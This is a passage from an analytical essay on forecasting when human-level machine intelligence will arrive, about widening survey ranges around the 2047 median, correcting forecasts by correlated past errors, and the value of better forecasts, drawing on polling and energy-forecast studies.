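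Readers who have seen only the year 2047 or its confidence interval need this wider range most. The full published curve is already wider, reaching 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, according to Adamczewski. If we treat the curve as roughly lognormal and add an independent shared error of a factor of two, those dates move only to about 2030 and 2122. But the curve is wide partly because respondents disagree, and disagreement doesn't measure shared error. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the curve, not only the year it reaches 50%.

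Shifting the forecast is more ambitious, because it requires knowing the direction of the error as well as its size. Suppose a panel's last forecast missed by e₁ and its next will miss by e₂. Both errors average zero and have variance σ², and their correlation is r. An analyst who corrects the next forecast by the whole of the last miss is left with an error of e₂ − e₁, so

mean squared error after a full shift = 2σ²(1 − r)

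If uncorrected forecasts have a mean squared error of σ² and successive misses have a correlation of r, shifting the next forecast by the full last miss reduces the mean squared error only if r is above 0.5. If r is zero, the shift doubles it. Correcting by only the fraction r of the last miss is safer, because it leaves a mean squared error of σ²(1 − r²), which is never more than σ².

A correlation of 0.5 between errors is hard to reach, even in election polls. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared the shared polling errors in different races in the same state and year, such as those for senator and governor, and found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. At 0.45, adjusting one race's polls by the full error in the other would increase the mean squared error by 10%, while adjusting them by 45% of that error would reduce it by 20%. AI surveys are years apart and concern a changing technology, and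 nobody knows the correlation between their errors.

AI forecasting errors have already changed direction. The best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were too early, and many forecasts of benchmarks and mathematics since 2021 have been too late. An analyst who responds to the recent misses by halving the wait for HLMI would move the 2047 date to 2035. This would reduce the error from 17 years to 5 if HLMI arrives in 2030, but increase it from 13 years to 25 if HLMI arrives in 2060. The range of 2035 to 2071 is only a partial safeguard because it includes 2060 but not 2030. The 95% range includes both.

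Energy forecasts provide some evidence that a widening factor can remain useful from one forecast to the next. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 forecasts of 1990 US energy demand that government analysts made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later forecasts were generally more accurate but had narrower ranges. Errors relative to the stated range had the same distribution across forecast years and energy types. An analyst who had learned how much to widen one set of ranges could therefore have used the same factor for the others.

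Widening forecast ranges can also go too far. The 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey contained the true value about 77% of the time, so doubling their width would have made them much too wide. Those forecasts covered only about a year, and no similar record exists for 20-year forecasts.

A range that is too narrow can also make research look less valuable than it is. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give an example with two options, one that pays nothing and one that pays 1 minus some unknown quantity. If the decision-maker thinks the quantity lies between −1 and 1, the second option can never do worse than the first, so learning more has no value. If the quantity could really be anywhere between −3 and 3, with all values equally likely, finding out its value before choosing is worth a third of a unit on average. Similarly, a government that is sure HLMI will arrive between 2046 and 2048 has little reason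 to pay for better forecasts, but it has much more to gain from early evidence if it accepts that HLMI could arrive in 2035 or 2071 and the evidence helps show which date is closer to the truth.
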